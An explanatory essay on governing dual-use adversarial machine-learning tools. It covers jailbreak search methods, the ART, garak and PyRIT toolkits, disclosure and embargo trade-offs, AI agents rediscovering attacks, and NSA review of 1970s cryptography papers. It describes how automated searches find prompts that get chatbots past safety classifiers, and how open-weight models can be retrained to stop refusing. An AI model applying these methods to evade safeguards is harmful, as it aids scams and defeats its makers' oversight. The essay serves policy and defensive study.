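# Governing adversarial machine learning tools that serve both attack and defense

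## What adversarial machine learning tools do, and who uses them

Adversarial machine learning is the study of inputs that make a machine-learning system fail, and of defenses against them. Spam filters were an early target. In 2004, researchers showed that altered junk mail could get past the simple models these filters used. The field now also covers face recognition, malware detectors and chatbots. Much of its work relies on adversarial optimization tools, which are programs that automatically search for inputs that cause a failure, scoring each attempt and improving on it. These tools are dual-use, meaning they have both legitimate and harmful uses. A person who wants to get past a chatbot's safeguards and an engineer who wants to repair them can run the same program. Several large companies release such programs for free, and people disagree about whether anyone should restrict their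 publication and spread.

### How a search finds a failure

A classifier is a model that sorts inputs into categories, such as spam and legitimate mail. Each input can be thought of as a point in a space with many dimensions (for an image, one per pixel value). During training, the model uses many labeled examples to learn boundaries between the categories in that space. The examples constrain the boundaries only in the regions where they lie. Elsewhere, a boundary's position is a by-product of training and may not match where a person would draw it.

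An adversarial example is an input on the wrong side of such a border. It is often so close to an ordinary input that a person still sees, for example, a stop sign while the model reports a speed limit. A program finds one by repeatedly changing an input and keeping the changes that move the model toward the wrong answer. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), the taxonomy of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), traces the modern form of this search to two groups who developed it independently in 2013. Those groups needed full access to the model. Later researchers needed only the model's answers, typically fewer than a thousand. Others searched on a substitute model and used the result against the target, which often works because different models learn similar borders. Attackers can therefore still find adversarial examples when a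 model's internals are secret, but it takes them longer.

Defenses have a poor record. One pair of researchers bypassed ten methods for detecting adversarial examples, and another team got around thirteen published defenses. Vassilev and colleagues describe a recurring pattern in which inventors test their defenses against weak attackers and stronger attackers then break them. Three approaches have held up better, but each has drawbacks. Adversarial training adds correctly labeled adversarial examples to the training data. It takes a lot of computing and usually makes the model less accurate on ordinary inputs. Randomized smoothing adds noise to an input and takes the most likely prediction. This gives a mathematical guarantee, but only against changes up to a certain size and usually for only some inputs. Formal verification proves that a model behaves as intended, but nobody has made it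 work at the scale of today's large models.

A theoretical result also shows that if a language model has any probability of an unwanted behavior, some prompts will trigger it. Training that makes the behavior rarer without removing it therefore leaves the model vulnerable to those prompts. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, wrote in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that full robustness is "probably impossible" for any AI model.

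That claim is about whether an opening exists, not how much work it takes to find one. A defense can still succeed in practice by making the search take more effort than most attackers will put in. Anthropic's first Constitutional Classifiers are safety classifiers, smaller AI systems that check requests or answers and block those they judge harmful. Anthropic reported that they cut the success rate of jailbreak attempts from 86% to 4.4%.

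### Evasion, jailbreaks and the kinds of model

Evasion means altering an input so that a classifier or detector misjudges it. In the second half of 2020, the US identity-checking service ID.me found more than 80,000 attempts to fool its face checks. The people behind them wanted unemployment benefits and used masks, deepfakes or pictures of someone else. According to US prosecutors, a New Jersey man later wore wigs to get fake driver's licenses past the same service, as part of a $2.5 million fraud.

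A jailbreak is a way of prompting a model to get an answer it would normally refuse to give, whereas an evasion attack tries to make a model misclassify an input. The two overlap when a chatbot has a safety classifier, because a jailbreak then has to get past both the classifier and the model's own training.

A narrow jailbreak works for a few specific requests, while a universal jailbreak works across a wide range of forbidden ones. Anthropic adds a third category, the minor jailbreak, which unlocks only requests that were probably harmless and that the company had blocked as a precaution. A headline that a model "has been jailbroken" could refer to any of these. An attack's capability gain, or uplift, is what it lets someone do beyond what available tools already allow, and it can be close to zero even when the jailbreak works perfectly.

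How much a maker can do about a jailbreak depends on where the model runs. The maker of a closed model keeps the parameters on its own servers, so it can add classifiers, monitor for misuse and quickly change the model or these safeguards. Anyone can download the parameters of an open-weight model, and its maker cannot repair or recall the copies. Someone with a copy can run it without the classifiers, or retrain it until it stops refusing and no jailbreak is needed.

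Maple, Yucel and colleagues (2026), in *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0*, put 264 hazardous requests to eight open-weight models, first plainly and then rewritten with known jailbreaks. The average share of unsafe answers rose from 11.08% to 18.65%. In the three smaller models it rose by about 21 percentage points, while three of the larger ones gave fewer unsafe answers under attack, perhaps because they failed to understand the disguised request or had learned to refuse anything that looks like a jailbreak. Each attack was a single message that did not adapt to the model's replies, so the figures are a better guide to what someone can do with known techniques than to what someone can do by searching for an attack that works.

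### One search, four users

Suppose someone runs an automated search program against a bank's customer chatbot. The program sends a request the chatbot should refuse, such as one for help running a telephone scam. A second model scores the reply, and the program rewords the request based on the score and sends it again. It repeats this for some hours and saves the wordings that get the chatbot to comply.

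A criminal needs only one line of that file and has reason to keep it secret, because the bank will block the wording once it finds out. Microsoft's testers showed that such a scam is feasible. *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues, 2025) describes how they jailbroke a language model and connected it to speech software, creating a system that could talk a victim through a scam.

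An outside researcher might run the same search, send the file to the bank and publish only the success rate. The researcher's traffic to the bank's servers would look just like the criminal's.

The bank's red team, which attacks the system on its owner's behalf, runs the search before launch. The tools mostly save such a team time. Microsoft (2024) reported that in one test of a Copilot system, its red team generated several thousand malicious prompts and scored the replies in hours instead of weeks.

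Finally, an engineer wants the whole file, as long as possible, because the wordings can be labeled as attacks and used to train a safety classifier. Anthropic did something similar in June 2026, when it trained a new classifier against a bypass that Amazon researchers had found in its Fable 5 model. A weaker search tool would give this user a weaker defense, because adversarial training makes models more resilient as the attacks in the training data get stronger.

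These four people use the same code but differ in whether they have permission and in what they do with the results. Anthropic makes the same distinction for security testing in general, where legitimate and harmful cases can involve the same actions and differ only in who performs them and whether they are authorized.

It is less clear how often criminals use automated search. Researchers reviewed 4,600 web pages that a commercial phishing detector had marked as uncertain and identified 100 adversarial examples, which attackers had made by cropping, masking or blurring images rather than by running any optimization. Bullwinkel and colleagues quote a saying from that study, "real attackers don't compute gradients, they prompt engineer". They add that handwritten jailbreaks circulate far more widely on online forums than machine-made ones. This is good evidence that restricting search tools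 would have stopped few attacks up to 2024, but weaker evidence about the present, because the tools have become much easier to use.

### The public toolkits

The oldest of the three best-known toolkits is the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox, or ART, which IBM released in 2018. It deals mainly with classifiers and covers evasion as well as attacks that corrupt training data, copy a model or expose private data. Announcing it for IBM, Muppidi (2018) explained that it was free because "collaborative defense is the only way" for developers to get ahead of such attacks. IBM handed the project to the Linux Foundation in 2020. VentureBeat reported that IBM had developed it under a program of DARPA, the US military's research agency.

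The chipmaker NVIDIA backs garak, a security scanner for language models. According to NVIDIA's *garak* page, the tool aims to lift "the LLM security poverty line", that is, to give basic security testing to people who could not otherwise afford it. Its developers compare it to nmap, a program that both network administrators and intruders have used for decades to find open ports on a network.

Microsoft released PyRIT, the Python Risk Identification Toolkit, in February 2024 to help security professionals and engineers find risks in their own generative AI systems. It grew out of scripts that the company's red team had written for itself. The first release included well-known public jailbreaks. Microsoft has also built PyRIT into the AI Red Teaming Agent, a testing service inside Foundry, its commercial platform for building AI systems (Microsoft, 2025).

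The closest public measure of usage is each tool's number of stars, or bookmarks, on GitHub, which hosts the code for all three. The counts below come from releasealert.dev for ART, ecosyste.ms and Trendshift for garak, and *PyRIT* (Lopez Munoz and colleagues, 2024) and the ai-era wiki for PyRIT.

| Toolkit | Public since | Earlier count | Latest count |
|---|---|---|---|
| ART | 2018 | not available | about 6,000 (June 2026) |
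| garak | 2023 | 4,420 (May 2025) | about 10,000 (November 2026) |
| PyRIT | 2024 | 1,500 (July 2024) | 3,800 (May 2026) |

GitHub stars measure interest in a tool, but no public figure shows how many people run one or whose systems they run it against. Interest in garak more than doubled in eighteen months. Official bodies also treat the toolkits as part of defense. The NIST taxonomy lists garak and PyRIT as aids for developers, and the OECD includes ART in its catalogue of tools for trustworthy AI. If the US government restricted garak or PyRIT, it would be restricting software that its own standards body points developers to.

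These tools also require less and less skill. Microsoft now tells newcomers to PyRIT that they don't need to be experienced red-teamers to get involved. *Redefining AI Red Teaming in the Agentic Era* (2026) presents an AI agent from the company Dreadnode that takes a goal in plain language, assembles and runs the attacks, and writes the report.

### What people can publish, and where a rule can act

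"Publishing an attack" can mean at least five things, and each gives the reader more than the one before. With the bank's chatbot as the example:

1. The fact of a weakness: the chatbot will sometimes help with a scam. Customers and the maker learn that there is a problem, and an attacker learns that it is worth trying.
2. The general idea, such as that role-play tends to work.
3. The full method, in enough detail for a specialist to rebuild the attack.
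4. Working code, which someone with much less skill can run, and can aim at other chatbots.
5. Ready-made prompts, which anyone can paste in.

Maple and colleagues published their overall results, broad categories of attack and scoring rules. They withheld the prompts, templates, procedures and code, which they keep for authorized reviewers. They decided what to publish by asking whether a piece of information merely documents a weakness or materially reduces the effort, expertise or resources an attacker needs.

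The list is ordered by ease of use, which does not exactly match the order of danger. A ready-made prompt is the easiest thing to use and also the easiest to block, at least on a closed model. On an open-weight model, it keeps working for as long as people keep a copy of the model. A method for producing prompts stays useful longer than any one prompt, because whoever has it can produce new ones after each fix. Toolkits such as PyRIT and garak supply both code and prompts, but when the prompts were already public, the toolkits mainly save time.

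A rule can apply at six points. The earliest is funding, where an agency that pays for a tool, as DARPA did with ART, can set conditions before any code exists, though only for those who take its money. The next is publication, where a journal, an employer or a government can ask for changes or delay. This is the last point at which withholding a tool is fully effective, so Maple and colleagues treated each of their release decisions as irreversible. The third is code hosting. GitHub could take a toolkit down, but by November 2026 users had already made about 1,500 copies of garak on the site, besides any on their own machines. The fourth is sale, where a vendor can check its customers and a state can require a license. A rule on sales would cover Microsoft's commercial product but not the free version of the same software.

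The law can also act on use, by punishing people who attack a system without permission. This spares the bank's engineer and catches the criminal, but only if someone notices the attack and can identify the attacker. The sixth point is the target system. The maker of a closed model can add classifiers, close abusive accounts and fix the flaws researchers report, regardless of who has the tool, and a regulator can require it to do so. The maker of an open-weight model largely loses the ability to do this once it releases the parameters.

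## When publishing an attack helps defenders more than attackers

Stopping researchers from publishing an attack makes sense only if publication would help people who misuse it more than people who fix the weakness. *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (Shevlane and Dafoe, 2020) explains what determines which group benefits more. It starts from a dispute over GPT-2, a text generator that OpenAI announced in February 2019. OpenAI at first held back the larger versions because it worried that people would use them to mass-produce fake news and reviews. It called this "an experiment in responsible disclosure", borrowing a term from software security, where researchers who find a flaw usually warn the maker before they tell the public.

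OpenAI's critics drew on the same field to argue the opposite. Two master's students at Brown University rebuilt the model and published it to show that a malicious actor could easily do the same. One of them noted that software researchers often wait only about a month to publish, whereas OpenAI was waiting several. Shevlane and Dafoe thought both sides borrowed too freely from that field.

### What tips the balance

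How much a publication helps attackers depends partly on what they would have known without it. They may rediscover the attack independently or hear about it from other attackers. Researchers often argue that another group will soon publish the same result anyway. Shevlane and Dafoe do not accept this as a reason to publish, because every group could say the same. They suggest that researchers instead ask what decision they would want the whole field to make.

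Some attackers also don't follow research, and some published attacks take a lot of further work to use. Publication therefore makes the most difference to people in what Shevlane and Dafoe call the "Goldilocks zone", who are skilled enough to apply an attack but could not have discovered it. Who is in this zone depends on what researchers release. A new idea is most useful to experts who had nearly reached it, while code is most useful to people with less skill, since the experts could have written it from the paper.

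Publishing an attack helps defenders if it tells them something they didn't know, they read it, and more people then work on a solution. An effective solution also has to exist and reach the systems at risk, and it may not reach them even when everyone is paying attention. In 2003 the computer security researcher Matt Blaze showed how someone with one ordinary key could work out the master key to a whole building. The only complete remedy was to stop using master keys, which would have meant changing locks by hand all over the world. Locksmiths accused Blaze of irresponsibility, though publishing such findings was normal in computer security.

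Publishing a software flaw often helps defenders more than attackers, because a programmer can usually write a patch within weeks, the patch removes the flaw completely, and automatic updates carry it to users. Shevlane and Dafoe warn against assuming the same of AI, which criminals can use to exploit ordinary social habits. In one case, criminals used artificial speech to imitate a chief executive on the telephone, and no patch can remove the habit of trusting a familiar voice. Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively concluded that publishing AI research would harm security on balance "in a significant fraction of cases", and more often than publishing software flaws does.

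This verdict only partly applies to adversarial machine learning. Shevlane and Dafoe were mainly thinking of AI as the weapon. When AI is the target, the defender is often a company that can change the model for all its users at once, which is more like repairing a website than changing how people use the telephone. But the weakness may come from how the model learned, in which case there is no faulty line of code to correct.

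### Swire's model

The law professor Peter Swire had already asked when disclosure helps security in general. Computer experts say that there is no security through obscurity, while soldiers say that loose lips sink ships. Swire (2004), in *New paper on Security and Obscurity*, concluded that both clichés are often wrong. Swire's model has two variables, how much disclosure helps attackers and how much it helps defenders, which give four typical cases:

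| | Helps defenders little | Helps defenders a lot |
|---|---|---|
| Helps attackers little | Public domain | Open source |
| Helps attackers a lot | Military | Information sharing |

Coordinated disclosure fits best under information sharing, because the finding is valuable to both attackers and defenders, and the finder tries to get it to defenders first.

The model also explains why computer security differs from military security. According to the synopsis in the Cybersecurity Wiki's *A Model for When Disclosure Helps Security*, secrecy works much better against a first attack than against an attacker who can probe easily and repeatedly and learn from each attempt. Hackers can do this to firewalls, mass-market software and encryption. They can also do it to chatbots, because adversarial optimization tools automate repeated probing.

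In Swire's account, the open-source view assumes that disclosure gives attackers little help, improves the design of defenses and spreads those defenses to other users. If any of these assumptions fails, secrecy may work better, even in computing. Disclosure helps most when there are many users, no way to reach only the friendly ones and no authority that can order them to install a fix.

That describes an open-weight model well, but disclosure may do little good there. A bank that runs an open-weight chatbot could add a filter after learning of a jailbreak, but a criminal who runs the same model at home would not want to. Swire's conditions therefore favor disclosure because it helps the bank, while Shevlane and Dafoe's requirement that a fix reach the systems at risk favors restraint because the criminal would not apply one.

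Dave Aitel of the security company Immunity objected to Swire's comparison of computers with physical places. Aitel (2004) asked whether Swire would know if someone had hacked him that day, and then whether he would know if someone had stolen a chair. This is a good point about secrecy in particular, because a company that keeps a jailbreak quiet often cannot tell whether attackers already have it.

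Swire (2005), in *New paper on theory of disclosure for security & competitive reasons*, wrote that an organization's competitive reasons for secrecy are largely independent of its security reasons. So a company's wish to keep a flaw quiet is poor evidence that secrecy is safer. Swire also wrote that any actual decision depends on the size of the effects, which the theory cannot determine.

### The case for openness

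The case for publishing an attack is strongest when people cannot test a defense without it. *A Layered Input-Output Defense for Open-Weight Language Models under Adaptive Jailbreak Attack* (2026) points out that nearly all public collections of jailbreaks target undefended models. A new defense that withstands them has been tested only against attackers who knew nothing about it. Many published defenses later failed against stronger attackers, which suggests that this is a real problem.

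Supporters of openness also doubt that withholding attacks achieves much. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) notes that the code for most jailbreaking attacks is already public. *Claudini* (2026), a study in which AI agents developed new attack methods, argues that the weaknesses exist whether or not they are published, and that silence "only helps the attackers who would find them anyway".

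Testing a defense requires access to attacks, but that doesn't mean everyone needs access. *A Layered Input-Output Defense* itself offers its collection to researchers on request instead of posting it. *All you need to break LLMs* (2026) promises to release its code openly but withholds the ready-made prompts it generated. The fact that most attack code is already public is a good reason not to worry much about one more paper, but the argument is weaker than it looks because the public stock consists of papers that each added a little.

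Publishing an attack also helps defenders only if somebody builds the defense. Zhang (2026), in *AI Security Research Should Better Incentivize Defense Research*, sorted the papers cited in 16 overviews of the field and found 644 on attacks and 518 on defenses, or 1.24 to 1. At the four main security conferences, there were about 2 to 3.5 attack papers for every defense paper. Zhang attributes the gap to incentives: an attack has to work only once, against one version of one model, while reviewers expect a defense to hold across many models and against adaptive attackers. *Recognition Without Mitigation* (2025), an audit of research on AI agents built for hacking, found that at least 39% of the prototypes had public source code.

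These counts are fairly weak evidence against publication. One attack paper can prompt many repairs, and companies seldom publish the defenses they use, as Zhang acknowledges. Several leading AI conferences also had more defense papers than attack papers. Zhang wants more research on defense but does not ask for less on attacks.

Another argument for openness has weakened since it was made. *The Structural Safety Generalization Problem* (2025) urged researchers to expose weaknesses while language models were still unable to carry out harmful instructions in extremely harmful ways. That was reasonable in April 2025, but in August 2026 Barton-Cooper and Gleave wrote in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* that malicious actors already abuse the most advanced models.

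### The case for restraint

An attacker can use a ready-made prompt the day it is published, while a defender has to understand the attack, then build, test and install a fix. A researcher can delay publication but can't undo it. If only the system's maker can fix the weakness, the researcher can tell the maker alone. The UK AI Security Institute did roughly this with *Boundary Point Jailbreaking of Black-Box LLMs* (2026), warning the affected companies at least six weeks before publication and leaving important details out of the paper.

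This is a strong argument for delay and a weaker one for permanent silence. Other companies may have the same weakness in their models and will not learn of it from a private report to the maker. Customers cannot take precautions against a risk they have not heard of, and the maker is under less pressure to act. Private reporting also requires someone to receive the report, and Barton-Cooper and Gleave say that researchers still have no safe and reliable way to reach AI companies.

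Openness may also do less harm than it first seems. *Information Disclosure and the Diffusion of Information Security Attacks* compared software flaws that researchers had disclosed fully with flaws disclosed only to a limited group, and found that full disclosure made attacks spread faster. But according to the summary on the LSE blog, the attacks also ended sooner and the total was about the same.

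### Counting exposure

A calculation with invented numbers shows how much the effect of publication depends on the speed of the fix. Exposure here is the number of attackers who know a technique multiplied by the days until someone fixes the weakness. Suppose that 5 attackers know a jailbreak and that publication would raise this to 500. If nobody tells the model's maker, it needs 400 days to find and fix the weakness.

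| What happens | Attackers | Days | Exposure |
|---|---|---|---|
| The finder keeps it secret | 5 | 400 | 2,000 |
| Immediate publication, fix in 2 days | 500 | 2 | 1,000 |
| 30-day embargo, fix in place before publication | 5 | 30 | 150 |
| Publication, open-weight model that nobody can recall | 500 | 400 | 200,000 |

Immediate publication is better than secrecy here only because the fix is so quick. If the fix took four days, the two would do equally well, and if it took thirty days, publication would result in 15,000.

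The embargo leads to the least exposure because the maker works on a fix while only five attackers know about the attack. It would still beat immediate publication if the fix took up to 200 days. So anyone who wants to publish at once has to argue that the maker would otherwise ignore the warning, or that the attack will not stay secret. For the open-weight model, keeping the attack secret would lead to 2,000 attacker-days of exposure, and publishing it would make that a hundred times worse. The 400 days assumed here probably underestimate how long such a model stays vulnerable.

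The calculation treats all attackers alike. If most of the 500 are merely curious and one of the original five is a criminal gang, publication does less harm than the table suggests. It does far more if the 500 include someone who wants to build a weapon and lacked only this jailbreak. Attackers also vary greatly in skill. *AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) found about ten times as many universal jailbreaks through expert-guided search as through random search, in the two leading models where it found any.

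Rediscovery can also undo the embargo's advantage. If someone else finds the jailbreak and posts it on day 10, and the fix still arrives on day 30, exposure is 5 × 10 + 500 × 20 = 10,050, about five times the exposure from keeping the secret for 400 days.

### Whether a fix is possible

Fixability is how completely, quickly and cheaply defenders can remove a weakness once they know about it. The table is based on the assumption that a fix is complete. Barton-Cooper and Gleave are fairly optimistic about fixing jailbreaks, and write that companies can usually implement a fix once they learn of a jailbreak.

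Fixing one jailbreak may leave many others. *AI Security Leaderboard* found that Grok 4.5 no longer had the universal jailbreaks for biology that experts had found in Grok 4.3, but in every other subject it had about as many as before, or more. The same testers found no universal jailbreaks in Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol. Tests can miss jailbreaks, and Amazon's researchers did find a bypass in Fable 5, but the contrast suggests that how fixable jailbreaks are depends a lot on the model's maker.

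Studying an attack may also reveal something about models that don't exist yet, a benefit the table leaves out. Angell, Brinkmann and He (2025), in *Jailbreak Strength and Model Similarity Predict Transferability*, found that a jailbreak is more likely to work on a second model if it is strong against the first and the two models represent text in similar ways. They infer that the flaw lies deeper than incomplete safety training. If they are right, studying one jailbreak can help the makers of many models, but publishing it can also help people attack those models.

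Individual prompts often fail on other models, though. *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* (2026) reports that even when two models are trained separately with the same data recipe, a jailbreak that works on one may fail on the other. In *A Layered Input-Output Defense*, only 7% of the attacks that beat one defended model also worked when tried once on a different model with the same defense. Later developers probably learn more from the attack method than from the prompts, but the method also stays useful to attackers for longer. Maple and colleagues recommend that researchers consider how severe an attack is, how easily it scales, whether it transfers, and whether anyone can patch it before they decide what to release.

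### When AI agents can find the attack themselves

The calculation also assumes that the number of attackers stays at five. Coordinated disclosure of software flaws relies on a similar assumption. *SoK* (2026), a survey of AI in vulnerability research, explains that the usual embargo of about 90 days assumes that discoveries are rare and that nobody else is likely to find the flaw before the fix.

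For software, it is no longer safe to assume that an unpublished flaw is secret. According to the Linux kernel's documentation, quoted in Slashdot's *Linus Torvalds*, several researchers tend to find the same AI-discovered bugs at once, "often on the same day". Linus Torvalds, who leads the project, considers such bugs "pretty much by definition not secret", according to Tom's Hardware's *Linus Torvalds says AI bug reports*. Anthropic drew a similar conclusion about the flaws it reports to software makers, and *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026) shortens the company's embargo from 90 days to 30 for serious flaws and 45 for others, starting in January 2027. The policy allows more time for fixes that are unavoidably slow, such as those in critical infrastructure.

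Announcing that a weakness exists used to be the least revealing thing a researcher could publish, but it now gives away more. Madhavapeddy (2026), in *Just a rumour of a bug is enough*, describes how AI agents could find a flaw from a rough idea of what it concerned. Schneier (2026), in *AIs Compress Exploit Timeline*, quotes the programmer Simon Willison's view that the speed of such agents appears incompatible with current open-source embargoes. Withholding code also protects less than it used to, since *Jailbreak Foundry* (2026) presents a system that turns published jailbreak papers into working programs.

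In May 2026, AI models did not automatically rediscover known software flaws. In *Benchmarking Mythos-Linked Bug Rediscovery* (2026), the best of three models found two of six flaws, even though the researchers had told it which file to look in. Another found one, and the third found none. Stronger models have appeared since.

*Claudini* is more directly about attacks on AI, and its results support both publishing and withholding. Its agents started from more than thirty published methods and produced attacks that outperformed all of them. Two agents running on different companies' models independently arrived at the same idea, which suggests that a new method may not stay secret for long. But the agents mostly recombined the published methods and did much worse without them, so much of their effectiveness came from published research. Withholding what is already public would achieve nothing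 now, but withholding a truly new idea still might, because the agents rarely produced one themselves.

Jailbreaks also differ from software bugs because an attacker doesn't need to rediscover the researcher's jailbreak, only to find one that works. If a model has thousands of jailbreaks, hiding or fixing one protects almost nobody. Hiding and fixing each one is worthwhile when a model has very few, so secrecy is most useful for the models that are already best defended.

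Suppose that AI agents let 50 attackers find the jailbreak in the earlier example instead of 5. Secrecy now gives an exposure of 20,000. The 30-day embargo gives 1,500, which is worse than immediate publication with a two-day fix. To match that result under an embargo, the maker would have to finish the fix within 20 days. For the open-weight model, publication still gives 200,000, so secrecy remains better, but by a factor of ten instead of a hundred. Automated discovery weakens the case for a long embargo most when a quick fix is possible.

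Shorter embargoes help only if defenders can keep up. *When Discovery Outpaces Remediation* (2026) models repairs as a queue and finds that faster discovery is not enough when flaws arrive faster than an organization can check and fix them. AI developers have some influence over whether defenders keep up, because attackers and defenders increasingly rely on the same models. *The Oracle's Gambit* (2026) argues that the defenders' head start then depends on how a developer releases its model, including the timing, which existing safety frameworks don't address. A developer can restore some of the time an embargo used to provide by giving defenders early access.

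## Review of cryptography papers by the US National Security Agency from the 1970s

In the early 1980s, some American cryptographers began sending their papers to the National Security Agency (NSA) before publication, although no law required it. The NSA intercepts and deciphers foreign communications and protects the US government's own. The arrangement was an early test of prepublication review, in which an author shows a paper to an authority before publishing it.

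According to a 1981 internal NSA history, the agency had a near-monopoly on American cryptography from the early 1950s until about 1970. Then computers began to exchange bank records and other private data, and businesses wanted encryption too. In 1976 Martin Hellman of Stanford University and his student Whitfield Diffie published the principles of public-key cryptography, which uses two related keys instead of one shared secret. The House Committee on Government Operations, in *The Government's Classification of Private Ideas* (1980), compares this to a mailbox with two combinations, one that anyone can have for putting messages in and another that only the owner has for taking them out.

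NSA regarded Diffie and Hellman's technique as classified, though they had worked without access to secret material. Wallerstein (1982), in *Voluntary Restraints on Research with National Security Implications*, an appendix to a National Academies study, explains that the agency feared foreign governments might adopt encryption it could not easily break, realize that their existing codes were weak, or learn something that helped them attack American codes. The first two fears are about the spread of defenses, whereas the worry about adversarial machine learning tools is that they spread attacks. The case is therefore better evidence of how prepublication review works than of whether attack tools need it.

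### Joseph Meyer's letter

In July 1977 Joseph Meyer, a member of the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE), wrote to the institute, which had published Hellman's work. He warned that the IEEE and its authors might face prosecution under arms export rules, which covered encryption. Meyer gave only a home address, but reporters at the journal *Science* found out that he worked for the NSA.

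Hellman and two students, Ralph Merkle and Steve Pohlig, were about to present new papers at a symposium at Cornell University. According to Corrigan-Gibbs (2014), Hellman had already asked NSA staff which topics to avoid, but they would not say. Stanford's lawyer thought publishing was legal, but warned that the university could not pay Hellman's fine or go to jail in his place. The lawyer also advised against letting the students speak, since a long court case would be harder on them than on a tenured professor. In October, Hellman gave the students' talks while they stood beside him on stage.

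The government took no action, and a Senate committee later found that Meyer had written on his own initiative, but his letter still changed who spoke at a scientific meeting. In May 1978 the Justice Department's lawyers concluded that the arms-export rules were unconstitutional where they restrained the publication of privately developed cryptographic ideas. They added that requiring prepublication review might be lawful with precise guidelines and procedural safeguards. The department kept the opinion private until a House subcommittee released it in 1980, so for almost two years researchers did not know that the government's own lawyers doubted the rules could lawfully stop them from publishing.

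### Secrecy orders on two inventions

The NSA had firmer legal powers over patents. Under the Invention Secrecy Act of 1951, the Patent Office must order an inventor to keep an invention secret if the head of a defense agency believes that disclosure would harm national security.

In April 1978 George Davida, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin-Milwaukee, received a secrecy order from the Patent Office for a device that enciphered computer data. Davida could discuss it only with federal agents, and risked a $10,000 fine and two years in prison for telling anyone else. The order gave no reason, end date or method of appeal. It was also hard to obey, because Davida was supposed to name everyone who had received a technical report on the device, and the report might already have gone to anyone who had asked the department secretary for a copy. The Patent Office withdrew the order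 in June, after newspapers took up the story.

Around the same time, three inventors in Seattle received a secrecy order on their patent application for a cheap voice scrambler for telephones and radios. According to Reason's *Data Privacy*, the Army representative who examined the application had advised against secrecy, and the inventors went to *Science* when their lawyers made no progress. The Patent Office withdrew the order in October.

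Vice Admiral Bobby Inman, who had become NSA's director in the month of Meyer's letter, defended the two orders differently. He called Davida's a bureaucratic error by middle managers, because the material was already public. He had approved the scrambler order himself after his staff disagreed about it, on the principle that uncertain cases should be decided in favor of national security. However, the internal history's passage on how NSA classifies information says that officials could assert "irreparable harm where little or none exists", and gives "patent secrecy for trivial devices" as its example. This is strong evidence against taking such assertions on trust, because the history was written for the agency's own staff.

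Inman also said that there would have been no secrecy order if Davida had simply published in a journal. The law thus applied to inventors who sought a patent but not to those who published immediately. NSA afterwards required a board of senior employees to agree before it requested an order, and it gave up 62 existing orders in one year.

### The dispute over research grants

Most academic cryptographers depended on the National Science Foundation for funding. In April 1977 two NSA officials visited the foundation and suggested that a presidential directive gave their agency control over cryptographic work. The foundation's lawyers had already looked for a law granting such control and found none. The foundation agreed to let NSA comment on grant proposals, but refused to accept reviews that advised against a project without giving reasons.

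Reviewing grant proposals did not alert NSA to the development of RSA, a public-key system. Ronald Rivest of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) used one grant to develop it with Adi Shamir and Leonard Adleman. According to an internal agency history quoted by Corrigan-Gibbs, the proposal "was so general that the Agency did not spot the threat". RSA went on to secure most encrypted internet traffic.

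In August 1980 the foundation told Adleman that it would not fund parts of a new proposal, citing an "interagency matter". Inman called the next day to say that NSA wanted to pay for the work instead. Adleman refused, fearing that the agency would classify the results and cut off the money if he objected. Rivest also had a proposal under review, and NSA had told the foundation that publishing the likely results of both projects would seriously harm national security.

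The foundation funded Adleman in December on the condition that he report any results that might need classification and delay publishing them for up to 60 days while officials reviewed them. MIT objected to the same wording in Rivest's grant. It considered a formal duty unnecessary because it already sent its cryptography papers to NSA when it sent them to other experts for comment. The two sides agreed on different wording, and Rivest received the grant in September 1981. The condition made prepublication review compulsory, but only for people who took the foundation's money.

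### From a failed bill to a voluntary scheme

An internal panel had given Inman three options for dealing with cryptography research: do nothing, seek a new law, or persuade universities and companies to cooperate voluntarily. The panel thought the damage was already too serious to do nothing. Inman tried to get a law passed, with a bill modeled on the Atomic Energy Act, which makes some information about nuclear weapons secret from the moment anyone thinks of it. The agency's history calls the bill "dead on arrival". Congress wanted fewer Pentagon restrictions on trade, and the Carter administration did not want to limit academic freedom. Hellman doubted that a law would have worked anyway, because researchers could give a hundred talks before they submitted a paper.

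That left voluntary cooperation. In 1980 the American Council on Education, an association of universities, set up the Public Cryptography Study Group with money from the NSF. Its nine members included mathematicians, computer scientists, university administrators, NSA's general counsel and Davida. They had no security clearances, so NSA could not show them the evidence that publication was dangerous. The general counsel asked them to accept the danger provisionally on faith, and they voted 7–1 to consider some form of restraint on publication. Cipher Deavours, an editor of the journal *Cryptologia* who attended as an observer, complained that few of the members knew any cryptology.

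The group first considered making review compulsory. It rejected the idea partly because it could not judge how much secrecy was needed, and partly because it expected researchers to cooperate more readily with a voluntary system. As Wallerstein describes it, the scheme it recommended worked like this:

1. NSA consulted the relevant technical societies and then decided which areas of research to cover.
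2. It invited authors in those areas to send in their manuscripts at the same time as they submitted them to a journal.
3. Its staff returned each manuscript promptly, and explained "to the extent feasible" any changes, deletions or delays they wanted.
4. An author who disagreed could appeal to a committee of five, two appointed by NSA's director and three by the president's science adviser.
5. The author and the publisher made the final decision. Neither had to take part, or to comply with what NSA or the committee proposed.

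An earlier draft specified that committee members would have security clearances. They could then have examined secret reasons NSA could not give the author, which would have partly solved the problem the study group itself had faced.

Davida was the only member to reject the scheme, and wrote a minority report against any restraints. He objected that nobody could reliably separate basic research from knowledge that applied directly to real systems. He had told Congress in March 1980 that microprocessors and modern programming languages could turn almost abstract ideas into working machines overnight. He also feared that a voluntary system would lead to a compulsory one, and that NSA would cite the group's report as proof that controls were necessary.

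Davida's fear of compulsion did not come true for this scheme, but a request from an intelligence agency can be hard to refuse even when compliance is voluntary. Deavours told Congress that NSA had caused authors to withhold three articles from *Cryptologia* before the scheme existed. One was his own 100-page paper on how Polish codebreakers had solved the German Enigma machine before the Second World War. He had sent it to the agency and asked for a reply in about two weeks. After three months, an official asked him not to publish because "it would hurt us". Deavours was willing to agree, but wanted "a decent reason". The scheme improved on this by promising explanations and an appeal.

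### The results and the end of the scheme

By 1982 NSA had handled about 46 papers under the new procedure. It judged that two of them had implications for national security, and it resolved both cases to the satisfaction of everyone involved. Review was a light burden by these figures, but they leave out anyone who declined to submit a paper or avoided a topic because of the scheme. They also don't show whether NSA was right about the two papers.

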